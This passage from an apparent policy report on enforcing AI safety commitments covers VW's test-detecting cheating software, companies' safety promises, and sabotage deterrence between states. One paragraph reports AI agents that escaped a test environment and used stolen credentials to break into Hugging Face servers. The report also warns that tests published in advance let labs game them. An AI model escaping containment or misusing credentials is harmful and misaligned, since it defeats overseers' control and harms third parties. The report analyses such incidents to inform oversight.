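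Iraq had difficulty proving that it had destroyed its weapons, and a lab could have even more difficulty proving that it had deleted a model. Inspectors can sometimes find traces of a buried chemical, but they can't rule out that a copy of a deleted model's weights exists somewhere else. A lab that wants to be believed should therefore let inspectors watch the deletion. A regulator that wants honest admissions should decide beforehand how much it will reduce the penalty for a lab that reports its own violation.

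Defectors from the Soviet Union and Iraq revealed more about those states' violations than the states had disclosed voluntarily. AI violations may be easier to detect than biological ones. AI companies have thousands of employees, many of whom move between rivals, so it would be difficult to keep a large violation secret for 17 years. Training a leading model also requires many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, whereas biological research can fit into ordinary laboratories.

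Responding in time may be much harder. Sanctions on Iraq lasted more than a decade, and the Agreed Framework collapsed after eight years. If the best open-weight models are only about three months behind the closed ones, a violator could gain or lose a lead while diplomats still argued about the evidence.

The rewards for cheating also differ. The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in war, and they brought it no benefit in peacetime. A more capable AI model can earn money from the day it is released, attract investors and speed up further research. This makes cheating more tempting, but it also gives governments more to take away. A company that depends on customers, chip suppliers and foreign markets has more to lose from exclusion than North Korea did in 2006.

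An arms control violator mainly endangered other countries, while a reckless AI developer may also endanger itself. If the developer is misinformed about that danger, evidence could persuade it to stop even without a penalty. Evidence that their weapons were dangerous would have done little to persuade Soviet generals to stop, because they wanted the weapons to be dangerous.

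## Why do companies break rules that it would pay them to keep?

Volkswagen cheated on American pollution tests for about nine years, which cost it many times more than obeying the rules would have. It did this even though companies ought to be easier to deter than the Soviet Union or Iraq. Companies exist mainly to make money, courts can take that money away, and their managers can go to prison.

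### A car that recognised its test

In 2006 VW was designing a diesel car for the United States. The American limit on nitrogen oxides, which cause smog and breathing problems, was about a sixth of Europe's, according to ProPublica's *How VW Paid 25 Billion for Dieselgate and Got Off Easy*. In the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, VW admits that supervisors in engine development realised they couldn't build an engine that met this limit and still attracted enough buyers. Their engineers wrote software to cheat the emissions test instead.

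American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published sequence of speeds. When the cars' software recognised that sequence, it ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it ran them much less, and emissions rose to as much as 35 times the limit. The cheating also made some cars more attractive. Those with larger engines used less of the fluid that neutralises the gases, so they could have a smaller fluid tank, a bigger boot and more time between services.

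By 2012, parts were failing in some VW cars. The company's engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they recognised a test. The new software also checked the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. VW added this feature to older cars in 2014 and told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

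A regulator that publishes its tests for AI models in advance would give labs a similar opportunity.

### Who knew?

Some engineers objected in the autumn of 2006 and took the matter to the head of engine development for the VW brand, who told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. When engineers explained the software to two other supervisors in 2012, both told them to destroy the document they had used.

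ProPublica reports that prosecutors identified more than 40 people involved, across at least four cities, three VW brands and the supplier Bosch. VW at first blamed a group of rogue engineers, but later quietly backed away from that claim.

It is less clear what Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive, knew. In May 2014 he received a memo predicting that American authorities would look for cheating software, but he says he doesn't remember whether he read it. An American prosecutor told a court that two employees explained the cheating to him "in unmistakable terms" in July 2015. Winterkorn denies that he understood the cause of the problem before September.

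A German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports that Jens Hadler, who had led diesel engine development, received four and a half years in prison. According to heise online's *Emissions fraud*, the four accused each other and Winterkorn, and saw themselves as scapegoats. Free Malaysia Today's *Four ex-Volkswagen managers found guilty over ‘dieselgate’* (2025) notes that Winterkorn's trial was still on hold because of ill health. VW had an interest in blaming its managers, who had an interest in blaming Winterkorn, so neither account settles how senior the people behind the decision were.

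### How outsiders found out

Regulators had outside help in discovering the fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads. According to ICCT's *Ten Years After Dieselgate*, a VW Jetta and a VW Passat emitted up to 35 times the legal limit. The third car, a BMW, did fine.

The researchers presented their results in March 2014. Regulators in California then questioned VW for more than a year, and VW's staff replied with false explanations and a recall that didn't fix the problem. In July 2015 the regulators refused to approve VW's 2016 diesel models for sale. On 19 August a VW employee, against instructions, told the regulators that the cars treated emissions differently during tests.

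### What would compliance have cost?

Nobody has published the exact cost of making VW's American cars legal. The best available comparison comes from *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that a suitable emissions system cost €687 per car in Europe. The table applies that price and several possible penalties to the roughly 585,000 cars with cheating software that VW sold in the United States.

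| | Per car | For 585,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions system at the European price | €687 | about €400 million |
| Highest penalty in four earlier cases involving cars and vans | $292 | $171 million |
| Legal maximum under the Clean Air Act | $37,500 | $21.9 billion |
| What VW paid in the United States | about $43,000 | $25 billion |

The earlier penalties and the legal maximum come from the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *Taking stock of the VW settlement agreement*. ProPublica's $25 billion figure includes compensation, car buybacks and a $2.8 billion criminal fine.

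The figure in the first row is probably too low because it leaves out larger fluid tanks and lost sales. Suppose compliance would have cost as much as $1 billion. At the old penalty rates, cheating would have paid even if VW had been certain to get caught. With a penalty of $25 billion, it would have paid only if the chance of getting caught was below 4%.

VW may therefore have misjudged the size of the penalty more than the chance of detection. In August 2015 its American lawyers advised that the largest fine so far under the Clean Air Act was $100 million, although they don't seem to have known that VW had been lying to regulators. The Global Fuel Economy Initiative argues that VW misjudged both the risk and the penalty, and that small past settlements may have encouraged it. On this account, VW was a misinformed violator, partly because regulators had been lenient.

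This doesn't explain the last 16 months. By April 2014, VW employees had given a supervisor a presentation on the potential fines, which were substantial, and the road tests had made discovery much more likely. Confessing then would probably have been better for VW than continuing to lie. But the supervisors who chose to continue would have had to confess to their own fraud, while the shareholders would pay most of the fine.

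VW seems to have started as a calculating violator that misjudged the penalty. It later resembled a disordered organisation, although a lack of information wasn't the main problem. Engineers reported the cheating to their superiors, who had personal reasons to hide it. Higher fines alone might not have helped at that stage, since they also make confessing more frightening. Protecting employees who reported the fraud to regulators, or greatly reducing the fine for an early confession, might have worked better.

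In Europe, where VW sold about 8 million of the cars, it had paid no major fine by early 2018. German prosecutors fined it €1 billion that June, much less than it had paid in the United States for far fewer cars.

### Safety in numbers

A company may have less to fear from breaking a rule if its competitors break it too. In 2021, in a case separate from the American fraud, the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and VW had colluded to limit how well their diesel emissions systems worked, partly by agreeing to keep the systems' fluid tanks small. Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that acting together lowered the three companies' expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million.

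Companies may break a rule together for three reasons. When a regulator catches several companies at once, each gets a smaller share of the blame. A company that is breaking the rule is unlikely to report a competitor for doing the same. A small tank doesn't look suspicious if every other tank is small. National authorities may also hesitate to punish a whole industry, especially one that provides 11% of Germany's manufacturing jobs.

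The size of the collusion's effect is uncertain. All the carmakers would have complied without it in one version of the analysis, while in another many would have broken the limits anyway and the three companies only went further.

AI labs could get some of the same protection without a secret agreement. If every leading lab shortened its safety testing in the same year, a regulator would have no careful lab to compare them with and might not want to penalise all of them. This is a reason to doubt models that treat each lab's violations as independent. It also complicates proposals for labs to discuss pacing with each other, since they could use the same meetings to agree to do less safety testing.

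### Three pictures of an offending firm

Robert Kagan and John Scholz argued in 1984 that regulators tend to see a company that breaks the rules in one of three ways. The first is as an amoral calculator, which breaks a rule when that pays. The second is as a political citizen, which usually obeys the law but resists rules it considers unreasonable. The third is as an incompetent organisation, which fails to supervise its staff or keep track of what the law requires.

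Each picture suggests a different job for the regulator. An amoral calculator needs a police officer who will detect and punish violations. A political citizen needs someone more like a politician, who will explain the rule and change it if the objection is sound. An incompetent organisation needs a consultant who will help improve its management. Kagan and Scholz thought all three pictures were partly right, and that a regulator who relied on only one would do harm. For example, treating a political citizen as a criminal can make it resist rules it would otherwise have followed.

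The amoral calculator and the incompetent organisation closely match this report's calculating violator and disordered organisation. The political citizen adds a different motive, an objection to the rule that neither a bigger fine nor better information would address. This type resembles an AI lab that refuses to slow down because it thinks the rule protects the leading companies.

VW had some features of all three. The instruction not to get caught fits a calculator. A senior engineer complained on video in 2007 that the California regulator "is not realistic", which is how a political citizen talks. ProPublica suggests that the fraud may have started with engineers who were afraid to tell their bosses that the company's goals and the law were incompatible, which is a failure of management. The political citizen fits least well, because companies don't usually protest against a rule by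 secretly cheating for nine years.

### From persuasion to closure

A regulator often can't tell which kind of company it is dealing with. *Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, addresses this with an enforcement pyramid that has persuasion at the bottom, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, and finally the suspension and withdrawal of the company's licence. The regulator normally starts at the bottom, moves up if the company doesn't cooperate, and moves down again if it does. Persuasion should settle most cases, partly because the company knows that harsher measures could follow, so the pyramid is widest at the bottom.

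Braithwaite later matched the levels to different kinds of actor. Persuasion suits a company that is willing to learn, penalties suit one that calculates, and removing the ability to act suits one that is incompetent or irrational. The regulator can tell which kind of company it is dealing with from the response to each step, so it doesn't have to know in advance.

The VW case shows both the strength and the weakness of this approach. Regulators questioned VW for more than a year with little result, because its supervisors had decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. The truth came out within weeks of the regulators' refusal to let VW sell its new models, but VW had kept selling earlier models in the meantime.

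That delay would be much more serious in an AI race. If persuasion, warnings and fines took three months each, a lab could race for nine months before the regulator tried to take away its chips. A regulator can start higher up the pyramid when the danger is great, but it then loses some of the information from the lower steps. If the regulator lacks the legal power or practical means to carry out the final step, a calculating lab has little reason to respond to the earlier ones.

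### Does punishment deter companies?

Evidence that laws, inspections, fines and other official measures deter corporate crime is surprisingly weak. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) found 265 eligible studies and calculated 25 average effects. Sixteen pointed towards less crime, but only four were statistically significant. Two of those four came from studies of regulatory policy, such as inspections, and two from studies of several measures used together. None came from studies of laws or punishment alone.

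The following results come from studies that compared companies at a single point in time. A positive correlation means that stronger measures went with less offending.

| Measure | Number of effects | Average correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | 10 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Regulatory policy | 18 | −0.06 | 0.31 |
| Several measures together | 6 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Even the correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending. The results for regulatory policy also conflict, since eight other effects, calculated by comparing groups of companies, showed a large and significant reduction in crime.

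More rigorous studies tended to find weaker effects, so the averages may exaggerate how well deterrence works. But official records could hide a real effect because they include only discovered offences, so extra inspections may prevent some violations while adding others to the statistics. Simpson and colleagues also note that companies generally face a low risk of detection and fairly small penalties. The research therefore can't rule out that very large penalties would deter companies that were likely to incur them.

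*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later review by most of the same researchers, reached similar conclusions using 80 effects from 58 studies. Among single measures, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and the result wasn't consistent across types of study. The research organisation 3ie, which grades such reviews, has high confidence in the earlier review by Simpson and colleagues but low confidence in this one.

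Both reviews connect the better results for combined measures to Braithwaite's ideas. The connection is reasonable but loose, because a study can combine inspections and fines without testing whether a regulator should start with persuasion and escalate from there. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, praises the later review for finding so many useful studies, but adds that those studies have limits for most of the review's tests.

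### Scoring the promises of AI companies

AI companies have mostly made promises rather than followed detailed rules, and the promises leave a lot of room for interpretation. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, covering safety before release, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out that the first seven signatories made promises about models more powerful than the current industry frontier. The eight that joined in September made promises about models more powerful than their own most advanced model. The promises therefore would not cover a model slightly weaker than a company's best one.

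The same study scored 16 companies, including Apple, which joined later, on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. A company could have excellent security and good reasons not to describe it, so these scores are a better measure of openness than of broken promises.

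At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies on severe AI risks, including the point at which a risk would be intolerable. Four more joined later. The policies were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By March 2025, the evaluation organisation METR had counted 12 companies with published policies. The other eight had clearly broken their promise by missing the deadline, although some of them weren't building the most advanced models.

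Lily Stelling and colleagues later scored the 12 policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A low score means that a policy is weak by those standards, but a company can still follow it fully.

### Broken, revised or disputed?

Individual cases are more informative than these scores, but only if the analyst distinguishes between a company breaking a promise while it is in force, changing the promise before acting, and claiming that the promise never covered what it did.

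Elon Musk's company xAI broke a promise about its safety policy. It published a draft in February 2025 and said that a revised version would follow within three months. It missed that deadline without acknowledging the delay on its official channels, and published the policy in August. The breach is easy to establish because the promise had a deadline, but it was minor, since publishing a document late is less serious than releasing a dangerous model.

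OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their safety promises. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its safety policy so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and still protect against severe harm. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models, but it dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that such commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

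A company that announces a change in advance hasn't deceived anyone, but a rival that relied on the old promise is still worse off. Both changes made safety depend more on what competitors do. In the evolutionary models, this is like switching from Always Safe to Conditionally Safe. A Conditionally Safe lab can help keep a pause going if everyone starts out careful, but it can also turn one lab's violation into several.

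Two other cases depend on how one reads the promise. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a safety summary weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had described the March version as experimental, and replied that it was meeting its commitments. The dispute is about whether giving the public access to an experimental model counts as a release. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain exploits a similar ambiguity.

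In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking a new California law that requires large developers to follow their published safety policies. OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as high-risk for cyberattacks. Its policy seemed to require extra safeguards against harmful actions by such a model itself, and OpenAI hadn't applied them. The company answered that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It admitted the wording was ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

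OpenAI's reading may be correct. But a company that writes its own policy, interprets it and assesses its own model can usually find a reading that allows a release. An outside body could settle such questions before anyone knows which company would benefit.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI revealed in July that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

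OpenAI said an internal investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals weren't about safety concerns or speaking out. It didn't say what information was involved.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI's stated reason was the way he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also say they fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement, and they urge the company to keep its promise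 to let outside safety monitors in.

Each side accuses the other of breaking a norm, and the published facts don't show who is right. The researchers could have broken a reasonable confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work. OpenAI could have enforced a real rule more strictly because the researchers' work was inconvenient. To judge, an outsider would need to see what the researchers shared, what their instructions allowed, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

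The dispute matters for detecting violations, whoever is right. Investigators learned the truth about VW sooner because one employee disobeyed instructions. If AI researchers become afraid to talk even to an evaluator their own company invited, outsiders will find fewer violations, and a modeler could mistake the lower number for good behaviour.

### Estimating how often labs defect

A modeler might use these cases to set the probability that a lab will defect. Of the 12 companies with safety policies, only xAI clearly broke a promise in the cases above, which gives a rate of 8%. If the modeler also counts revised and disputed promises as defection, the total includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the rate rises to 33%. Neither figure is a good estimate, because these cases attracted attention and nobody has a complete list of the promises that companies kept.

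Hidden violations are another problem because they make the observed rate too low. An observer in 2013 would have counted VW as complying with American pollution rules. If outsiders have a 20% chance each year of discovering each hidden violation, they will find only about half within three years. The modeler could double the observed rate to allow for this, but the 20% is a guess.

Fudenberg and Koh's measure of trust concerns a rival's rationality, not its record of keeping promises, so it would also be a mistake to replace it with a defection rate. A lab that gives up a unilateral promise because its competitors are racing may be rational, and might stop if they stopped. Counting it as a type that never stops would make a pause look less achievable than it is. But a lab that wanted to race anyway could give the same explanation. One way to tell them apart would be to see whether the lab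 restored its promise after its main rivals had made the same one and let inspectors check that they were keeping it.

Every company discussed here has behaved as though incentives mattered. That is weak evidence about how companies would behave in a final race to superintelligence, where keeping a promise could mean giving up the lead. The known cases are more useful for identifying mechanisms to include in a model, such as conditional promises, ambiguous wording and managers who don't personally pay the company's fines.

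Random audits would give a better estimate of the rate of broken promises. The ICCT exposed VW with road tests of only three cars, but it was looking for a discrepancy in emissions that anyone with the right equipment could measure. With AI companies, auditors could choose 20 specific promises at random and check them against internal records. If they found two broken promises, the estimated rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 32%. Modelers should then run their model across that whole range, and separately for promises that are expensive to keep.

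## Would the threat of sabotage deter a reckless rival?

No auditor or court can make another nuclear power stop training an AI model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states instead threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

They argue that a state would fear a rival close to superintelligence. If the rival kept control of the AI, it might use the AI to develop weapons that could defeat a nuclear deterrent. If it lost control, the AI might threaten everyone. Either way, the state's survival is at risk, so the state has a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds. The clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and might turn a lead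 of a few months into an overwhelming one.

The possible responses form an escalation ladder, from spying and covert interference through open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. To keep a small attack from starting a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain the ladder to each other in advance, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections to distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary consumer service.

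For the threat to restrain both sides, each state has to:

- see how far its rival has got
- believe that the rival would carry out the threat
- value its survival more than winning
- control its own AI projects
- recognise a limited attack as limited

### Changing a rival's mind or stopping its project

Sabotage could end a rival's bid for dominance through deterrence, where the threat changes the rival's choice, or through denial, where the sabotage itself stops the bid whatever the rival wants. Only deterrence requires a rival that weighs consequences.

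Suppose a state would gain W by winning the race and lose L if sabotage stopped it, compared in each case with holding back. If p is the chance that its project survives sabotage, the state races when

p · W > (1 − p) · L

In the table below, L is 50 for every actor, and the true chance of surviving sabotage is 20%.

| Kind of actor | W | p, as the actor sees it | p · W | (1 − p) · L | Choice | Chance that the project succeeds |
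|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating violator | 100 | 20% | 20 | 40 | holds back | 0 |
| Misinformed violator | 100 | 40% | 40 | 30 | races | 20% |
| Violator with unusual aims | 300 | 20% | 60 | 40 | races | 20% |
| Disordered organisation | 100 | 20% | 20 | 40 | leaders order a halt, but the project continues | 20% |
| Never-stopping type | any | any | – | – | races | 20% |

The threat of sabotage deters only the calculating violator. Another violator ignores it because it values winning more, and the misinformed violator ignores it because it overestimates p. Denial is less selective, since the sabotage, if carried out, has the same 80% chance of stopping each of the other four projects. Proof that sabotage works might also change the misinformed violator's mind, but a saboteur that proves it can get into a data centre also shows the owner what to repair.

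L may be much smaller than 50. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. On that view, L covers little more than wasted money and broken equipment. If L is 5, the calculating violator compares 20 with 4 and races too.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps going. A threat against the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, may push the rival towards safer ones, and protecting its project from attack diverts resources from research. This is a reasonable defence of a smaller claim, that the threat slows a race and perhaps makes it safer. To prevent the race, the saboteur would have to raise L by threatening things outside the AI programme, which also raises the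 risk of war.

In one respect, sabotage should deter better than the fear of an AI catastrophe. In Tan's model, that fear has no effect because both players suffer the catastrophe whoever deploys the AI. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike, where the fear of retaliation does deter because a state can escape retaliation by not attacking. Tan's condition for a first strike is the same as the inequality above, apart from the cost of launching the strike, with p as the chance of disarming the enemy. Sabotage would give the AI race the same structure, provided that a state can escape sabotage by holding back.

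### Can a state see what its rival is doing?

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the threat of sabotage can deter a reckless rival, and gives four reasons in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). First, spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Second, a breakthrough could come faster than an intelligence agency can confirm it. Third, the work is spread over many sites, with at least a dozen labs developing frontier models in the United States alone. Fourth, spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its research, so the monitoring can itself cause a crisis.

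A state could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. The second mistake might be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that 5% of a rival's large projects are real bids, and that analysts flag 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. If the state attacked every flagged project, about 68% of its targets would be harmless.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects to be punished anyway has less reason to hold back. Iraq similarly had less reason to disclose its weapons programs when it expected sanctions to continue whatever it disclosed. For the calculating violator in the table, racing is worth 20 − 40, or −20. If f is the chance that it holds back but loses 50 to a mistaken attack, holding back is worth −50f, so racing is the better choice when f is above 40%. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to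 attack on suspicion and so tries to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They add that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond, and that inspections could improve visibility. They are right that states would spy on each other anyway. But poor visibility is a bigger problem under MAIM, because a policy of attacking suspicious projects makes each mistake more dangerous.

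It isn't obvious how states would get to the inspections. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis finds the plan circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win access for inspectors, but a state needs that access to know when to make the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with espionage and move to inspections as the danger gives them a reason to cooperate. That could happen, but the threat would then be least reliable at the beginning, when neither side had seen it work.

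### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Even a state that saw its rival's project clearly might not dare attack it. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could block it.

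The target can make threats too. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. They might not even want to stop an American project. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller suggests that China could let the Americans develop AGI first, steal the results and try to make better use of them.

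Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI projects are easy to attack. Large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most labs have poor security, and a state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. This example is weaker than it looks, since rivals may have left the grid alone for other reasons. A training run is also harder to recognise as a provocation than a national blackout, because training runs are ordinary business.

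That difference affects who counts as the norm-violating actor. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments currently regard training an AI model as legitimate and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous, so the saboteur would be breaking the norm. Hendrycks and Khoja consider sabotage self-defence against a bid for total power and expect norms to change as officials come to understand the danger.

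Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take a position between the two. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that seems harmless. But they think a state might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the rival's AI was evidently improving itself at an explosive rate. The threat would then become believable only when little time remained to carry it out. Abecassis would set the limit much earlier, when a rival makes advanced chips or concentrates them in data centres. An earlier limit is easier to monitor, but a state would have to threaten an attack while the danger still looked remote.

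### An enormous prize makes the threat more credible and less effective

Abecassis also doubts that delay would deter a state that expects to win permanent dominance. In the inequality, a large enough W outweighs any fixed L, and if W were infinite, even the slightest chance of success would justify racing.

But a small prize can also undermine deterrence, because it gives the saboteur little reason to risk a war. Suppose the saboteur would lose as much from the rival's victory as the rival would gain (W), and expects to lose 60 through retaliation if it attacks. With an 80% chance of success, it attacks only if 0.8W is above 60, so its threat is credible only if W is above 75. Even a credible threat deters the rival only if 0.2W is below 40, which means W is below 200, so deterrence works only when W is between 75 and 200.

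| Chance that sabotage works | Saboteur attacks if W is above | Rival holds back if W is below | Can deterrence work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67 | 450 | yes, over a wide range |
| 80% | 75 | 200 | yes |
| 50% | 120 | 50 | no |

With these numbers, deterrence depends heavily on how well denial works. It also depends on the two sides valuing the prize similarly. A violator with unusual aims might put W at 300 while the saboteur puts it at 100. The saboteur would then wrongly expect its sincere threat to deter the violator.

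Leaders may overestimate the prize. James Fearon, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI couldn't make a state highly confident of destroying a well-prepared enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike. The defender could use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and keep critical systems off networks. If Fearon is right, the winner of the race still couldn't safely invade a nuclear power, and W is far lower than advocates of racing assume.

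*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly questions whether winning would bring complete domination. It mainly criticizes racing rather than MAIM. It lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, but suggests that carefully designed deterrence might be part of an alternative, alongside international cooperation. Persuading a rival that it would gain less from winning than it expects would work on a misinformed violator without any threat, but would not affect a government that wants to win for its own sake.

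Deterrence also fails if a state expects holding back to be worse than racing. In the table of five actors, holding back is worth zero, but a state that holds back may fear that its rival will win. If it sees a 25% chance of that, and losing is worth −100, holding back is worth −25. Racing is worth −20 to the calculating violator, so it races. Each state therefore has to believe that sabotage would stop its rival's project as well as its own.

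### When an attack reaches the wrong people

A threat against a government influences that government's choices, but in the United States private companies build the most advanced models. Abecassis notes that officials may let these companies continue for fear of losing the race. A disordered government may order a halt, only for a lab to evade it. Sabotage can still damage the lab's computers, but the government may see this as an attack on a country that was trying to comply. A private warning that gives the government time to find and close the project would suit this case better, though a calculating violator could use that time to protect its data centres.

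The saboteur can be disorganized too. If an intelligence agency chose a more destructive attack than its leaders had approved, the target couldn't easily tell whether those leaders had meant to escalate.

Secrecy creates another difficulty. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on the victim knowing who attacked it, because the prospect of sabotage can deter either way. They also say that early attacks can serve as a warning that a rival has crossed a line. Both claims can be true, but not of the same attack. If engineers blame a software fault for a ruined training run, the sabotage has delayed the project without warning anyone. An open attack warns the rival clearly, but it also puts the rival's leaders under pressure to retaliate.

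### What if the rival races at all costs?

Hendrycks and Khoja consider a rival that pursues superintelligence whatever the consequences. They recommend escalating step by step. If the rival ignores each step, refuses inspections and protects its project, other states will have good evidence of its intentions and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect this to happen, because they believe no state would keep racing if faced with such a response.

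That belief assumes that no rival is the type that never stops. Escalating step by step, as a regulator does with an enforcement pyramid, can still help to identify such a rival, although a state that refuses to back down may instead be misinformed or disordered. Once a state has ignored every threat, the only option left is denial, which means making it unable to continue.

Sabotage would have to work repeatedly to stop a rival that rebuilds after every failure. If a project has a 20% chance of surviving each round, the chance that it survives at least one is 49% after three rounds and 67% after five. Abecassis gives several reasons to expect sabotage to delay a project rather than end it. Developers can return to a version of a model saved before the sabotage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In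 the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, sabotage often slowed both countries' AI projects but never halted them, although this is a small sample.

Delay could still help the saboteur a lot if it used the time to negotiate or improve its defences. But keeping advanced AI from a nuclear power that never stops pursuing it would probably require years of attacks on chip factories, power supplies and rebuilt data centres. It is hard to see both sides continuing to treat that as a limited conflict.

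Some RAND researchers would prepare for a rival's progress instead of attacking it. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each keeps up in AI, watches the other closely and makes its infrastructure harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises a resilient AI industry and defences against new AI-enabled weapons.

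These plans depend less on the rival being rational, because good defences help against any attacker. They also avoid wars over false alarms. But they leave a reckless rival free to continue, and hardened data centres would offer little protection if that rival lost control of a superintelligence. Mazarr expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly, which would give defenders time to adapt. If a recursion produced a sudden jump, MAIM's supporters would have the better case for acting early. States can't easily keep both options, since the defences that make an AI programme resilient also make it harder to sabotage.

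### Terrorists and other groups without a data centre

To counter terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend nonproliferation rather than MAIM. This means keeping advanced chips, the weights of dangerous models and the most harmful capabilities out of terrorists' hands, to limit what they can do regardless of their goals. That approach suits a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which responded to the threat of a police raid by attacking sooner.

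A group that wants to misuse a finished model doesn't need a large project of its own, so there would seldom be one to sabotage. Fearon considers individuals and small groups with access to biological weapons a bigger danger than a state with superior AI. Fearon reasons that if AI let anyone design and release a deadly pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

Nonproliferation becomes harder as technology improves. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models actors that compare the value of an AI capability with the cost of getting it. After a leading lab demonstrates the capability, better hardware and algorithms reduce that cost, so more actors find it worth pursuing. If a capability is worth 10 to one group and 2 to another, neither will pursue it at a cost of 20, only the first will at 5, and both will at 1. Controls on chips and weights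 can slow this process, but a control that works only while the capability is expensive will eventually fail, even if nobody's intentions change.

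## Do agreements and laws hold if one actor ignores them?

Sabotage and nonproliferation are suited to rivals that nobody can persuade. Most other proposals for governing AI depend on companies and states agreeing to hold back, so a single refusal can undo them. In a November 2026 essay on AI legislation, Dario Amodei warned that even if most frontier companies operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

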